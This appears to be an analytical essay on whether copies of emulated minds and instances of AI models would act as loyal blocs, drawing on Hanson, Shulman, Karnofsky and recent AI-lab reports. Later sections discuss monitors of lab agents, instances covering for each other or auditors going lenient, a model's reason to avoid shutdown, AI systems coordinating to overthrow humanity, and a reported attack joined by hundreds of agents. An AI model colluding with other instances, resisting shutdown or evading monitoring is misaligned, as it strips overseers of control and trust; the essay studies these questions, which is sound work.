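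The difficulty comes after the copying, when the copy remembers agreeing to the terms but no longer has the husband she had when she agreed. *Your Clone Wants to Kill You Because You Assumed Too Much*, a LessWrong post, argues that people are bad at predicting their own reactions, and worse in more novel situations. The writer had expected to hate managing people but rather enjoyed it. Ruth may be just as wrong about how she would feel if she were the copy without a home. Hanson thinks emulations who can veto being copied would feel more ownership of their existence. That might make them more willing to accept the terms, but it would not make up for what they had lost.

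An emulation economy could avoid some of these losses, because much of what people own there would be virtual. In a passage Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson explains that several copies of a team could share one large virtual space and rarely meet, or a new team could move to a "parallel world" that looks like the old one. The second Ruth could then have a house just like the first Ruth's.

She could have a husband too if the firm copied him. In *Help Me Imagine*, the copied group is a community of fifty to a few hundred people, including most of its members' friends and lovers, so nobody has to start again alone. This would not help Ruth if Daniel were still a biological human or refused to be copied. Both problems would be common in the first years of scanning, when few families would consist entirely of emulations.

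Twins offer little guidance here. The essayist Gwern notes in *What If Everyone Was A Clone?* that identical twins tend to choose quite different partners, so genetic clones might seldom compete for the same man. But both Ruths remember marrying Daniel, so they did not choose him separately.

The same problem arises when a business runs many copies of one person. In the 2006 exchange between Hanson and Hughes, Hanson imagined an emulation called John Smith who needs 10,000 workers. Running an emulation costs $1 a year, but the law has pushed the wage up to $100, so a legal workforce would cost $1,000,000 a year. John could instead secretly run 10,000 copies of himself for $10,000 a year, and Hanson presumed that the copies would not complain.

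He wanted to show how hard it would be to enforce a high wage, but the example also assumes that the copies are loyal. John saves $990,000 a year by paying each copy $99 less than the legal wage. If he had promised beforehand to share the savings equally, the copies would have little to complain about, but he would gain almost nothing. If he keeps the money, 10,000 people know about the hidden computers, and each of them is as willing as John to break a promise for money.

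### Competing for the same work

A copy's closest competitor is usually another copy of the same person, who has the same skills and would accept about the same wage. Hanson expects clans of copies to stop their members from competing or arguing with each other. A clan copied from a woman named Ruth could, for example, let only one of its lawyers bid for each client.

All the copies of Ruth want the best client, so somebody has to decide which copy gets that client. The clan could rotate clients, or pool the fees and divide them equally. Pooling would end the quarrel over clients, but it would give each lawyer less reason to work hard. In a pool of 600 lawyers, each would keep only 1/600 of any extra fees she earned.

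The clan could instead train its members for different trades. Shipping lawyers and patent lawyers do not compete for clients, but they work on different problems with different people. This training would therefore reduce rivalry between the copies but also make them diverge faster, so each copy's behavior would be a less reliable guide to what the others will do.

The ban on arguing also makes it harder for a clan's managers to notice that its members are drifting apart. In the text quoted on Econlib, Hanson suggests that copies who openly disagree would come to see themselves as different people, which is why a clan might discourage it. But if the Ruths keep their complaints to themselves, the managers may learn of a split only when half the lawyers leave.

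### Who ends and who continues

One morning Ruth splits off a spur to read a lease. Both remember planning dinner with Daniel, but only one will be there. Hanson expects emulations to see a spur's ending as a part of their own life that they choose not to remember. If Ruth's copies held that attitude, it would remove the conflict.

In the 2006 exchange, Hughes was less confident. He mentioned David Brin's novel *Kiln People*, in which copies last only 48 hours but still agonise over whether they are the same person as the original or separate people with a right to life. Hughes's worry is reasonable, although a novel is not evidence of how emulations would feel. A spur has little time in eight hours to develop interests of her own, but she starts with every interest Ruth had at nine o'clock, including any wish to survive the day.

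Hanson's remedy for workers who live longer is to keep teams together. In trades that employ emulations in large numbers, he expects team members to start together, end or retire together, and spend most of their free time with each other, so Ruth would not have to watch her colleagues carry on without her.

Conflict could still arise between teams. Suppose a firm runs a hundred copies of Ruth's team and orders fall by a tenth. The firm closes ten of the teams, and the Ruth in each would rather it had closed a different one. Because her friends and her copied husband are on the same team, she has more to defend than she would alone. In specialised trades, where Hanson expects associates to coordinate less over when they start and retire, it may not be possible to end a whole team at once.

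Gwern speculates that clans of genetic clones might develop extreme codes of honour, under which a member who failed would kill herself to free resources for the rest. He bases this on social insects, in which natural selection favours helping relatives. Insects had millions of years to evolve that behaviour, whereas a clan of emulations would need an original who already had the disposition, or would have to train it into her copies.

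### Subclans with different histories

Members of a subclan can be loyal to each other rather than to the whole clan. Suppose there is almost no shipping work left, and the 600 copies of Ruth who practice shipping law ask the 400 who practice patent law to pay for their retraining. The patent lawyers share forty years of memories with them but have worked in a different field since the split, and the money would come from their own training budget. Either group could claim to be acting in the clan's interests.

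In a 2006 discussion of whom redistribution should help, Hanson leaned towards the view that copies would diverge quickly enough for people to treat them mostly as individuals, not as clans. He added that nobody should be very confident about such questions. If copies diverge that quickly, it is harder to see why they would still borrow, bargain and vote together, as he later predicted in *The Age of Em*. He could answer that copies need not feel close to make a useful contract. The contract would then hold the clan together, and its members' common origin would matter much less.

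Hughes agreed that most copies should count as separate, but he thought a group of copies might be networked so tightly that they shared one consciousness and never developed separate identities. Such a group would have no separate members who could quarrel. It would need a way to combine minds, which Hanson treats as a variation on his main scenario.

Gwern expects deep loyalty within a clan but also considerable disagreement. He argues that political and religious views are not very heritable, so clan members would differ over them even with the same genes and similar upbringings. Ruth's copies would at least start with the same politics, since they start with the same memories. But if one copy then works for shipowners for ten years while another sues them, their shared genes may do little to keep them in agreement.

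He also describes how accumulated knowledge could hold such a clan together. Over generations, the clan would learn what suits its members and build that knowledge into their surroundings. If members were prone to coeliac disease, for example, the clan's cooks would use no gluten, and a member who left might discover why only when she fell ill years later. Ruth might stay in her clan for similar benefits. But if all 600 shipping lawyers left together, they could take much of the clan's knowledge with them, so the prospect of losing it would deter a subclan less than a single member.

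### The wish to be different

Hanson predicted in 1994 that members of a million-copy family would strive to be different. He supported this with the claim that growing up together makes identical twins differ far more than growing up apart does.

Twin research does not seem to support him. In *Why Are We Different*, the economist David Friedman (2006) discusses *No Two Alike*, Judith Rich Harris's book about why people with the same genes and the same home turn out differently. According to Friedman, identical twins raised together are about as different as identical twins raised apart, so living together evidently has little effect on how alike they are. Even conjoined twins, who have never been apart, differ from each other. Friedman finds Harris's explanation interesting but complains that she proposes no way to test it.

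Twins can also differ without growing distant. Segal (2017) reports that identical twins are closer than fraternal twins whatever their age or sex, and whether they grew up together or apart. Their closeness, like their cooperation in experiments, need not come entirely from a shared childhood, which gives some reason to expect closeness between copies who have never met. But meeting someone so similar is a rare event for a twin raised apart, and a Ruth who has already met 4,000 other Ruths may feel differently about meeting another.

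Hanson's own remedy is for emulations to find their individuality in their work teams. He had already predicted this in the chapter *What Will It Be Like To Be an Emulation?* (2014). In the text quoted on Econlib, he adds that members of large clans would feel secure about their personality and early life, and would think about them less. For example, Ruth could be an individual by being the only Ruth on the Rotterdam team, even if she were otherwise like the other Ruths.

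This might well prevent quarrels within the clan, but the people Ruth cares about most would then belong to other clans. If the clan wanted its lawyers to strike and the strike would ruin the Rotterdam team, she might go to work. Hanson's answer to the wish to be different therefore makes a clan more likely to be peaceful but less likely to act as a bloc.

### A prisoner's dilemma between exact copies

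Two selfish copies might still cooperate if each expected the other to make the same choice. Suppose two exact copies of Ruth are in identical rooms, and each must press a button marked "share" or "keep". They cannot communicate, and each cares only about her own payoff. If both share, each gets a payoff of 3. If both keep, each gets 1. If one keeps and the other shares, the one who keeps gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

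Someone who reasons causally judges a choice by its effects, and Ruth's choice has no effect on what happens in the other room. If the other Ruth shares, Ruth earns 5 by keeping and 3 by sharing, and if the other Ruth keeps, Ruth earns 1 by keeping and nothing by sharing. By this reasoning, Ruth should keep. The other Ruth reasons the same way, so they get 1 each.

In evidential reasoning, Ruth considers what she should expect if she makes a given choice. The other Ruth has the same mind and is looking at the same buttons, so she will almost certainly press the same one. Ruth can therefore expect 3 if she shares and 1 if she keeps. So she should share, even though her choice does not affect what the other Ruth does.

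The philosopher David Lewis examined this disagreement in his 1979 paper *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*. In Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophers in 1969, someone can take either a closed box alone or both that box and another containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected her to take that box alone, and left it empty otherwise. Evidential reasoning favours taking only the closed box, while causal reasoning favours taking both because her choice can't change what is already inside. Lewis, who sided with causal reasoning, argued that the two prisoners face the same problem, since each prisoner's choice serves as a prediction of the other's.

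Philosophers still disagree about which kind of reasoning is right, but knowing how the original person reasons is enough to forecast what a clan would do. A clan could test that on a few copies before making more.

The evidential argument weakens as the copies become less alike. Let *p* be the probability that the other Ruth makes the same choice, whichever choice that is. Sharing then has an expected payoff of 3*p*. Keeping has an expected payoff of *p* + 5(1 − *p*), or 5 − 4*p*. Sharing is better when

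*3p > 5 − 4p*

which means that *p* has to be above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. For copies who split a minute ago and are in identical rooms, *p* is close to 1. It could be much lower if one of them had since gone bankrupt, or had just learned that another sibling cheated her. They could still have the same sense of humour and the same taste in music, but only their similarity in this particular decision counts.

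The argument also doesn't apply to many conflicts within a clan, because the copies face different decisions. The Ruth who kept the house has to decide whether to let her sibling move in. Her sibling, who has no house, faces no such decision, so letting her in would give the owner no evidence of getting anything in return. A spur deciding whether to stop at the end of the day is in much the same position.

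If a million copies of the same lawyer are all tempted to undercut each other by accepting a lower wage, each has some reason to think that if she gives in, the others will too. This evidential reasoning could keep wages up without inspectors. But a lawyer who has just lost her only client knows she has a reason to give in that most of the other copies lack, so her choice is weaker evidence of what they will do.

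Before the split, the two kinds of reasoning lead to the same choice. If Ruth cares about both of her future copies, she can train herself to share with other copies of herself, and that training will cause both copies to share, so even a strict causal reasoner should approve. This is close to Shulman's argument for making copies care about each other in advance. It requires the training to last, but the copies don't have to stay similar enough to predict each other.

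### How long loyalty might last: an illustration

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Suppose a copy helps a sibling when

*w · b > c*

where *b* is the benefit to the sibling, *c* is the cost to the helper and *w* is the weight she gives her sibling's welfare compared with her own. The rule has the same form as the biological one for helping relatives, with *w* in place of genetic relatedness. Relatedness between copies never changes, whereas *w* can fall as they diverge.

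Let *w* start at 0.9 and decay with a time constant of ten years, so that after *t* years of separate experience

*w = 0.9 · e^(−t/10)*

If *b* is 3 and *c* is 1, a new copy values the benefit to her sibling at 2.7, which is more than the cost, so she helps. She stops when *w* falls to 1/3, which happens when *t* is 10 · ln 2.7, or after about 9.9 years. In a fifty-year career, she would decline to give this kind of help for about the last forty years.

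A spur who works for eight hours never gets near that point, because her *w* falls by less than 0.0001. A selfish copy starts with a *w* of zero and never helps, however short her life is. Ending copies early can therefore preserve only the loyalty they started with.

These are years of the copies' own experience. At a thousand times human speed, which Hanson thinks would be typical, 9.9 years pass in less than four days. A human manager could therefore see the copies in a legal department go from cooperating to being rivals within a working week.

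Loyalty would also last longer when the help brings a larger benefit. If the benefit is 10 instead of 3, the copy keeps helping for about 22 years. If it is 1.1, she does not help even on the first day, because 0.9 times 1.1 is less than 1. Members of such a clan might rescue each other from kidnappers decades after the split but would rarely do each other small favours.

The smooth decay is also an assumption, as Hanson leaves open whether copies would lose their common identity gradually or in steps. Suppose *w* stays at 0.9 until a copy joins a new team, then drops to 0.2. She then values the same benefit at 0.6 and stops helping at once, even if she and her sibling split only last month. With gradual decay, a clan could keep its members helpful by replacing them every nine years, but if loyalty fell in steps, it would first have to find out which events caused the drops.

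## Which assumptions hold for copied AI systems

Today's artificial intelligence (AI) systems are already software, so copying one doesn't require scanning a brain. A developer trains a *model*, a fixed set of numbers called weights that determine how the system responds to its input. Each running session of the model is an *instance*, and a company can run as many instances from one file of weights as its computers can handle.

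Suppose a company trains a model called Portia that drafts contracts as well as Ruth does. Portia's weights correspond to Ruth's saved state, and all its instances correspond to her clan. If the company trains one version further on shipping law and another on patent law, the instances of each version resemble a subclan. Whether Portia's instances would behave as economists expect Ruth's copies to depends on six assumptions.

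| Assumption about emulations | Why AI might fit the clan forecasts better | Why AI might fit them worse |
|---|---|---|
| Copying is cheap and exact | Every instance has the same weights | Instances follow different instructions |
| Copies earn, own and can refuse copying | No copy refuses work or undercuts the rest | No copy borrows, insures or votes through a clan |
| Loyalty draws on evolved human feeling | Training could instil concern for other instances | Training could remove it |
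| Nobody can redesign or merge minds | Merging what instances learn keeps them alike | Retraining can change or replace a whole clan |
| Each copy has one continuous life | Short-lived instances have little time to diverge | They have no career or old age for a clan to look after |
| About a thousand originals compete | A few models could do most of the work | Their owners may make the decisions |

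### Who has extended the forecasts to AI

Shulman applied his argument to AI from the start. In the abstract of his 2010 Oxford talk, he begins with programs that could replace human workers in almost every kind of job, whether or not they came from scanned brains. He compares groups of related programs to multicellular organisms and social insects. He sees the same danger to human values and the same help with global coordination as in his paper on emulations.

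The comparison with cells in a body suits AI instances better than it suits emulations. Only eggs and sperm pass on a body's genes, so a skin cell gains nothing in the long run by multiplying in ways that harm the body. An emulated lawyer who can copy herself can gain, because her copies can fill every vacancy in her trade by accepting a lower wage. An instance of Portia may be able to start helpers, but only on computers that the company controls. As long as it cannot obtain its own weights, it has no more to gain from multiplying than the skin cell does.

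In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom includes coordination among the advantages of digital minds, arguing that a clan of identical or nearly identical programs with a common goal would avoid the disagreements that hold back large human groups. But identical programs can have different goals. For example, two instances of Portia could represent opposite sides in a lawsuit.

Anna Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, also expects many copies of one AI to have fewer coordination problems. She considers emulations more predictable because they would start with human values, while AI systems could have a far wider range of values. A bloc of AI copies might therefore be as united as a clan of emulations, but pursue a purpose nobody expected. Salamon also doubts that an emulation economy would last. If human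 researchers can design an AI as capable as themselves, emulated researchers can do it faster. Ruth's clan would then soon be competing with something like Portia.

Holden Karnofsky's essay *The Duplicator* (July 2021) imagines a machine that instantly copies people, and argues that advanced AI could have similar effects. In one example, copies of Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, could work at every level of the company because they could communicate easily with him and would make the decisions he would make. Karnofsky adds that the copies could also start new companies. If a copy founded a rival to Google, it would no longer be part of the bloc.

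Karnofsky's main argument, about economic growth, does not require copies to be loyal. In his example, 100 people produce 100 units of resources in a year, every ten units pay for one more copy, and new ideas raise productivity by 5 per cent. The next year, 110 people produce 115.5 units. They have more ideas and can afford more copies, so growth speeds up whether the copies cooperate or compete.

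A later essay on Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, *AI could defeat all of us combined*, considers AI systems that coordinate to overthrow humanity. It assumes this coordination, so it is not evidence that copies of one model would coordinate. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Karnofsky draws heavily on *The Age of Em* but finds it overly specific, and he doubts that its world would have much in common with a real one full of digital people.

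Hanson treated AI as a separate subject. In George Mason University's *AI As Software Broad Analysis*, a funding proposal from May 2015, he distinguished three routes to human-level AI: brain emulation, a steady accumulation of software tools, and a breakthrough in the design of minds. He asked for three years to study the accumulation of tools. He planned to assume that AI costs and benefits follow the patterns of existing software and that no single organisation dominates, then compare the results with his emulation scenario.

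A world of software tools might contain nothing like a clan. A law firm could use one vendor's program to search cases and another's to draft contracts. Each program might run on a million computers, but loyalty between its copies wouldn't be an issue. Hanson also thought the transition to such software would be easier to forecast than a transition to emulations, because software below human level is worth far more than a partial emulation. A program that does half of a lawyer's job can find buyers, so customers and governments would have warning of the change.

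Current models have features of both scenarios. A company sells Portia as it would any other program, but one set of weights can do many kinds of work, as one emulated mind could. Caplan expects employers to copy the most obedient people, so he thinks Hanson overstates the difference between emulations and AI.

### The same weights for opposing clients

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, expects that developers will be able to reuse the computers that trained a powerful model to run millions of instances of it, at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. A million instances at ten times human speed would do ten million years of human work in a year. Ruth's clan has to finance hardware for every new copy, whereas Portia's developer already has a lot of hardware when training ends. The first capable model in a trade could therefore spread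 faster than the first emulated lawyer.

Ruth's copies change with everything they experience, but Portia's instances keep the same weights however many contracts they draft, so they also stay more alike in this respect. Instances differ because of the text they work with, such as their instructions, their clients' documents and the record of their work so far.

That text can be enough to set two instances against each other. Suppose a shipowner and a charterer are in a dispute, and each hires an instance of Portia with the instruction "get the best terms for your client". The instructions are identical, but they refer to different clients, so the instances have incompatible aims. This resembles the dispute between the two Ruths who both want the house, except that each Ruth cares about herself, while the instances are acting for their customers. A developer that trained its instances to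 put their common origin ahead of their clients' interests would lose both customers.

Developers also usually build some randomness into a model's choice of words, so two instances with the same weights and instructions can still act differently. An instance's own choice is therefore weaker evidence of what another instance will do than an exact emulation's choice would be of what its copy will do.

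### Who gets the money

Ruth's copies earn wages, pay for their hardware and keep what is left. When a customer uses an instance of Portia, the customer pays the company and the instance earns nothing. The company also decides how many instances to run, subject to demand and the supply of computers.

The owner of the leading model sets the price for all its instances, which helps keep prices up. Suppose the competing lawyers A and B are now AI models, with the same output and running costs as before. A's owner can set the price just below 1 per contract, so that B cannot cover its costs and each instance of A brings in nearly 110 a year against running costs of 100. With a million instances, the owner makes a profit of nearly 10 million a year. Emulated copies of A could get the same premium only by agreeing on a price, and any of them might break the agreement by taking a job for less.

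The owner loses this control if it publishes the weights. Anyone with suitable computers can then run A, and competition pushes the price down towards 0.91, where an instance only just covers its running costs. This case is closest to Hanson's original forecast, although the owner would have no obvious way to recover its training costs.

Most of the reasons for clans to form institutions disappear as well. Portia's instances have no savings to pool or votes to trade, and they do not borrow, so no lender will refuse credit to the rest when one of them defaults. Customers might still hold the whole clan responsible for one member's behaviour. If an instance of Portia leaks a client's secrets, other clients have good reason to worry, since their own instances have the same weights. But the company loses their business, so it has the incentive to investigate and to retrain or withdraw the model,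 whereas Ruth's siblings would need to set up a clan government to do that.

Nobody asks an AI instance for permission to copy it. Karnofsky warns that digital people would need protection against a rule like "Whoever owns a server can run whatever they want on it", because server owners could force copies to work or run experiments on them. AI companies operate under something close to that rule today, subject to licences and general law. Karnofsky assumes that digital people would be conscious, which is much less clear for AI models. If the law ever allowed AI systems to refuse work or keep their earnings, the arguments about clan credit and clan wages would apply to them.

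Owning the copies also differs from controlling them. In a comment on Caplan's review, Hanson pointed out that emulations cost money whether or not anyone pays them, and that controlling them "isn't always so easy". He asked readers to consider how much control stockholders have over public companies.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raises the same problem in *What fully automated firms will look like*, which Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* quoted in January 2025. The essay describes firms staffed by future AI systems that can do almost anything a human can, and Patel is only 25 per cent sure that this picture is roughly right. He imagines Google replacing its 30,000 middle managers with copies of an "AI Sundar". He thinks this would end the principal-agent problem inside the firm, which arises when someone hired to act for another person has other aims. But the problem between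 the firm and its shareholders would get worse, because the AI managers would know almost everything about the business while the shareholders would know no more than they do now.

Even the first half of this claim depends on what AI Sundar is trying to achieve. Copying ensures that the managers agree with each other, but they may not share Google's goals. If the first copy cared more about Google's size than its profits, so would the other 29,999. In a firm of human managers, someone who didn't share that preference might notice the mistake.

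### Training for loyalty or against it

Shulman expects clans to look for originals who are willing to die for a common cause, and then strengthen that willingness through training. AI developers depend much less on finding the right original. In training, they could reward or penalise a model for helping other instances when doing so makes it perform worse on its own task.

Developers could also make the help depend on the situation. In the rule *w · b > c*, the weight *w* that Ruth gives to her sibling's welfare comes from her feelings and may fade over the years. A developer could try to train Portia to act as though *w* were 1 for instances on its own side of a case and 0 for instances on the other side. If the training worked, this concern would not fade with time apart, but it would apply only where the developer wanted it to.

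A model such as Portia also has no evolved fear of death, whereas Ruth's spur starts the day with whatever wish to survive Ruth had that morning. But developers train language models on human writing, in which people fear death, put their families first and sacrifice themselves for their countries. A model may imitate any of this unless later training prevents it. An instance with an unfinished task also has a reason to avoid being shut down, though a weaker one if another instance can take over.

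The evolutionary part of Shulman's argument is less convincing for AI. He argues that self-sacrificing clans would outcompete others because they could delete copies freely and experiment on thousands of them. AI companies already do both. Models compete on what customers pay for, and since any developer can end an instance when its task is done, a model whose instances cared about each other would gain no advantage from accepting deletion.

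Customers do pay for teamwork. If a group of instances finishes a project sooner when they share information and cover for each other's mistakes, developers have a reason to train them to cooperate. But if a bank uses one instance of Portia to approve loans and another to audit the approvals, that training might make the auditor too lenient. The bank can protect itself by using another developer's model as the auditor, just as a firm could choose an auditor from outside Ruth's clan.

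### Merging what the copies learn

Hanson saw no easy way to merge two minds, so Ruth's clan has to train somebody in both shipping law and patent law. But Portia's developer can train one model on the records of both kinds of work.

Dwarkesh takes this much further, imagining a central "mega-Sundar" that sends out specialised copies and absorbs what they learn. The copies would send back some of their knowledge as written summaries. Models might also exchange their internal numerical representations directly, or engineers might edit the central model's weights to add a particular insight. Developers would make the copies by distillation, training smaller models to imitate the large one.

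Updating the weights would limit how far instances diverge. Suppose 1,000 instances of Portia work separately every day, and every night the company trains a new version on all their records. The next morning, all 1,000 start from the new version. No two of them ever have more than a day of separate experience, far less than the 9.9 years it took Ruth's copies to stop helping each other in the invented example of fading loyalty.

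Frequent merging also spreads mistakes. If a client persuades one instance to accept a worthless guarantee, and the company trains on that record as a success, every instance may accept such guarantees the next day. A false lesson learned by one of Ruth's copies affects only that copy and anyone later copied from her. Merging would also make a second opinion from another instance less useful, since both would have learned from the same cases.

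Sharing notes has a different effect, because the company can choose which instances receive them. The shipowner will not let the notes on his case reach the instance that works for the charterer. Each client's instances would share a memory, and an instance of a rival developer's model could share it too if the client gave it the same file. Hanson expects emulations to identify with their work teams more than with their clans, and shared notes could push AI systems in that direction. Two instances of Portia at different firms might have less relevant information in common than Portia and a rival model at the same firm.

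Dwarkesh predicts "approximately no miscommunication" once models can exchange their internal representations, but he also mentions an advantage of discrete symbols, such as words. They force a model to compress what it communicates into a useful insight. Words also let a person or a monitoring program read the messages between instances.

Developers can redesign models as well as merge them. One reader of Caplan's review suggested keeping an emulation's intellect and removing its self-awareness. Hanson replied that nobody knows of a part of the brain that could be cut out to do this while leaving the rest working. Salamon thinks enhancing emulated brains may be possible in principle, but they "can become inhuman fast" once people edit them. AI developers routinely retrain their models, so a clan's name is a less reliable guide to its members' behavior than it would be for emulations. If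 the company changes how Portia handles confidential information, a client who trusted last year's version has to test the new one.

### Laboratory agents compared with spurs

AI companies now run large numbers of short-lived workers. In September 2026, Anthropic published figures on how much of its research Claude performs. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, in August about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. An agent is an instance that carries out a task in many steps, for example by writing a program, running it and correcting the errors.

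These agents resemble spurs but are short-lived for different reasons. *Book Review* quotes Hanson's estimate that mental fatigue lowers a person's performance by about 0.1 per cent a minute, while rest restores about 1 per cent a minute. After an hour's work, Ruth is about 6 per cent less effective and needs six minutes of rest. Starting another rested copy avoids the break, which is why Hanson expects many spurs to last about an hour. AI agents do not tire, so their working time depends instead on the length of the task, how much text an instance can take into account at once, and how soon early mistakes spoil later steps.

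A spur also starts with more relevant knowledge than an agent does. When Ruth splits off a copy to read a lease, the copy remembers the client's habits and the clause that caused trouble last year. An agent starts with the general knowledge in its weights and whatever is in its instructions and files. When another reader of Caplan's review asked why anyone would keep an emulation running after it had finished a task, Hanson answered that workers in many jobs learn useful things over time about customers, tools and suppliers. A spur inherits that knowledge from the worker she was copied from, but an agent can use it only if somebody has written it down or trained it into the model.

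Spurs are as capable as the person who assigns their work, but AI agents may be less capable than the people who supervise them. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. It found no area in which Claude worked fully autonomously. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, later reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to a statement by the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. For now, the 30,000 agents are closer to a very large junior staff than to spurs of the best researcher.

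Karnofsky, like Shulman, expects experiments that try many temporary copies (spurs) and keep only the best. He suggests that the others might accept this if they could retire and run at a very slow speed. A laboratory can run a hundred agents on one problem and keep the best answer without offering the other ninety-nine anything. This makes agents cheaper than spurs, but nobody has to find out whether the agents would agree to the arrangement.

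At Anthropic, a monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out. The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI* reports that the agents made more than a billion decisions in August and that the company blocked about one in 47,000, which comes to at least 21,000 blocked decisions. If 30,000 agents running around the clock made all of those decisions, each of the 30,000 places on the platform would have had one blocked about every six weeks on average.

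A separate system reviews what the agents have already done, partly to catch problems that develop gradually across several agents. Mint reports that it flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and that about 50 of the most serious cases, or one in 2,000, reach a human. The published totals do not separate blocked actions that were careless errors from those that were attempts to break a rule, so they are weak evidence about whether agents would protect each other.

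Shulman imagined a government that assigned a loyal copy to watch every other resident. Anthropic's monitoring has a similar reach within one platform, but the company runs it and can change it. Neither the agents nor the monitors need to belong to a clan with aims of its own. A company that used the same model for both jobs would have to consider whether the monitor missed the kinds of mistakes it would make itself, even if the monitor was not acting to protect the agents.

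### Ten models or a thousand people

Hanson expects about a thousand originals to supply most emulated labour, but the number of AI models could be far smaller. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo considers a future with one to five leading companies, each running a million copies of its one to three smartest AIs. He says that "basically 10 minds" would get to decide almost everything.

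Training costs are one reason to expect so few, because they favour a model with many customers just as they favour a large clan. The other reason is that a developer can train the same model as both a lawyer and a pilot, or make two specialised versions of it, whereas a person has only one career's worth of time to learn.

Dwarkesh expects the specialised versions to have different skills but share most of their factual knowledge, because storing facts takes few parameters. Llama-7B, a small language model with seven billion parameters, contains more about physics and leaking drains than any non-expert knows. If a human-level model had a trillion parameters, adding another seven billion would enlarge it by less than 1 per cent. A plumbing model and a physics model could then be two subclans of the same original.

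Some forces work against such extreme concentration. An employer with a simple task may prefer a small, cheap model to the most capable one if the small model produces more per unit of hardware. A bank that wants a second opinion on Portia's contracts should buy it from a different developer. Models may also lose their lead much faster than people would. Ruth's clan could dominate shipping law for decades, whereas a better model might replace Portia within a year. If Portia's developer also makes the replacement, the developer keeps its position even though Portia's clan has disappeared.

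The number of copies is also a poor measure of power. Dwarkesh suggests that Google might spend $100 billion a year running mega-Sundar, a central AI system for top-level decisions, because better decisions could be worth that much. That single system could then use as much hardware as a large population of workers. In Hanson's scenario, clans compete for most of the jobs, but in this one what matters is who controls the most expensive computation.

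Dwarkesh also asks why an automated economy would need more than one firm. The economist Ronald Coase explained firms as a way to avoid the costs of arranging every piece of work through the market, so lower coordination costs inside firms should make them larger. An AI company could also copy a whole team that worked well and send it into another industry, which a successful company today cannot do with its staff. Dwarkesh still doubts that one firm would take over everything. He argues, drawing on Gwern, that a firm's internal plans need an outside test, which profits and losses provide. A firm with no competitors left could keep making the same mistake for a long time.

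Hitzig (2025) gives another reason to expect more central control. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planning fails because the knowledge it needs is scattered among people on the spot. Hitzig's model of property rights suggests that powerful AI would weaken this objection by recording knowledge that used to exist only in people's heads and letting decision-makers process far more information. Ruth's copy in Rotterdam might keep some independence because only she knows which port agents are reliable. If Portia's records contain the same information, head office can choose the agents itself.

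The owners of such systems would also need fewer people. Anthropic has described a possible future in which companies of 100 people do the work of organisations with 100,000, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. An organisation of 100,000 people contains many who might refuse or report an illegal order. In a company staffed by instances of one model, every instance might refuse at once if the developer had trained the model to do so, but otherwise there might be nobody left to object.

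Kokotajlo doubts that even the owners would be in control. He says that right now nobody gets to decide what values those ten minds have, because researchers have not solved the alignment problem of how to give an AI system the values its developers intend. A company could then decide how many instances of Portia to run and what to charge for them, and still be wrong about what the instances would do if they had a chance to act together.

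## What copies of AI models have done so far

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing, most of them instances of one model, joined an attack on another company. This superficially resembles a clan acting as a bloc. Other evidence from 2025 and 2026 bears on whether early originals would keep their lead and whether copies treat each other better than they treat strangers.

### How long a leading model stays in front

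Hanson thought in 1994 that copies of the first few dozen people scanned might keep their head start over later emulations. AI models have less time to build on a head start because developers keep replacing them. Research published in 2026 covers Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7, three versions of the same Anthropic model.

An early emulation would learn from every year of work, so a rival would have to put in those years too. An AI model improves with work only if its developer trains a new version, and a rival developer can overtake it by training a better model from the start.

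Short leads make training costs harder to recover. In the earlier example, each of a million shipping lawyers had to earn 100.02 a year for fifty years to pay for training that cost 1,000,000. If the clan had to recover that cost during a lead of only seven weeks, each copy would have to earn at a rate of about 107 a year. In a clan of ten, the rate would be more than 740,000 a year. A model that loses first place can still find customers, so real developers are under less pressure than this to recover costs quickly, but frequent replacement favours those that already have many customers.

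The best model also doesn't necessarily do most of the work. If each model led for seven weeks and customers took six months to switch, the latest three or four leaders would share the market, and one developer might have made all of them. Frequent replacement therefore makes it unlikely that one early model will keep its lead, but a few developers could still supply most of the work.

Buying models from several developers may add less variety than hiring several people. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found that models from different companies make similar errors and similar strategic decisions. If a bank pays for a rival model to check Portia's contracts, that model might miss the same clause Portia missed.

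### Cooperating with a similar player

Kundu and colleagues also tested whether models cooperate with players who resemble them. They gave nine models a prisoner's dilemma, told each one how similar the other player was, from 0 to 100 per cent, and ran each decision ten times. When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Two instances of one of these models would both defect and do badly, so similarity alone did not produce cooperation.

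Six of the nine models went from always defecting at a score of 0 per cent to always cooperating at 100 per cent, and reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70 per cent of runs when the score was 80 per cent, but in none when it was 100 per cent.

A simple theory fits much of this behaviour. Suppose both players are cooperating, and let *b* be the probability that the other player will switch if one of them does. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. A player who switches to defecting can then expect

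*b · 1 + (1 − b) · 3 = 3 − 2b*

which is less than 2 when *b* is above one half. The two Ruths needed a probability of 5/7, partly because their payoffs were different and partly because neither could take the other's cooperation as a starting point.

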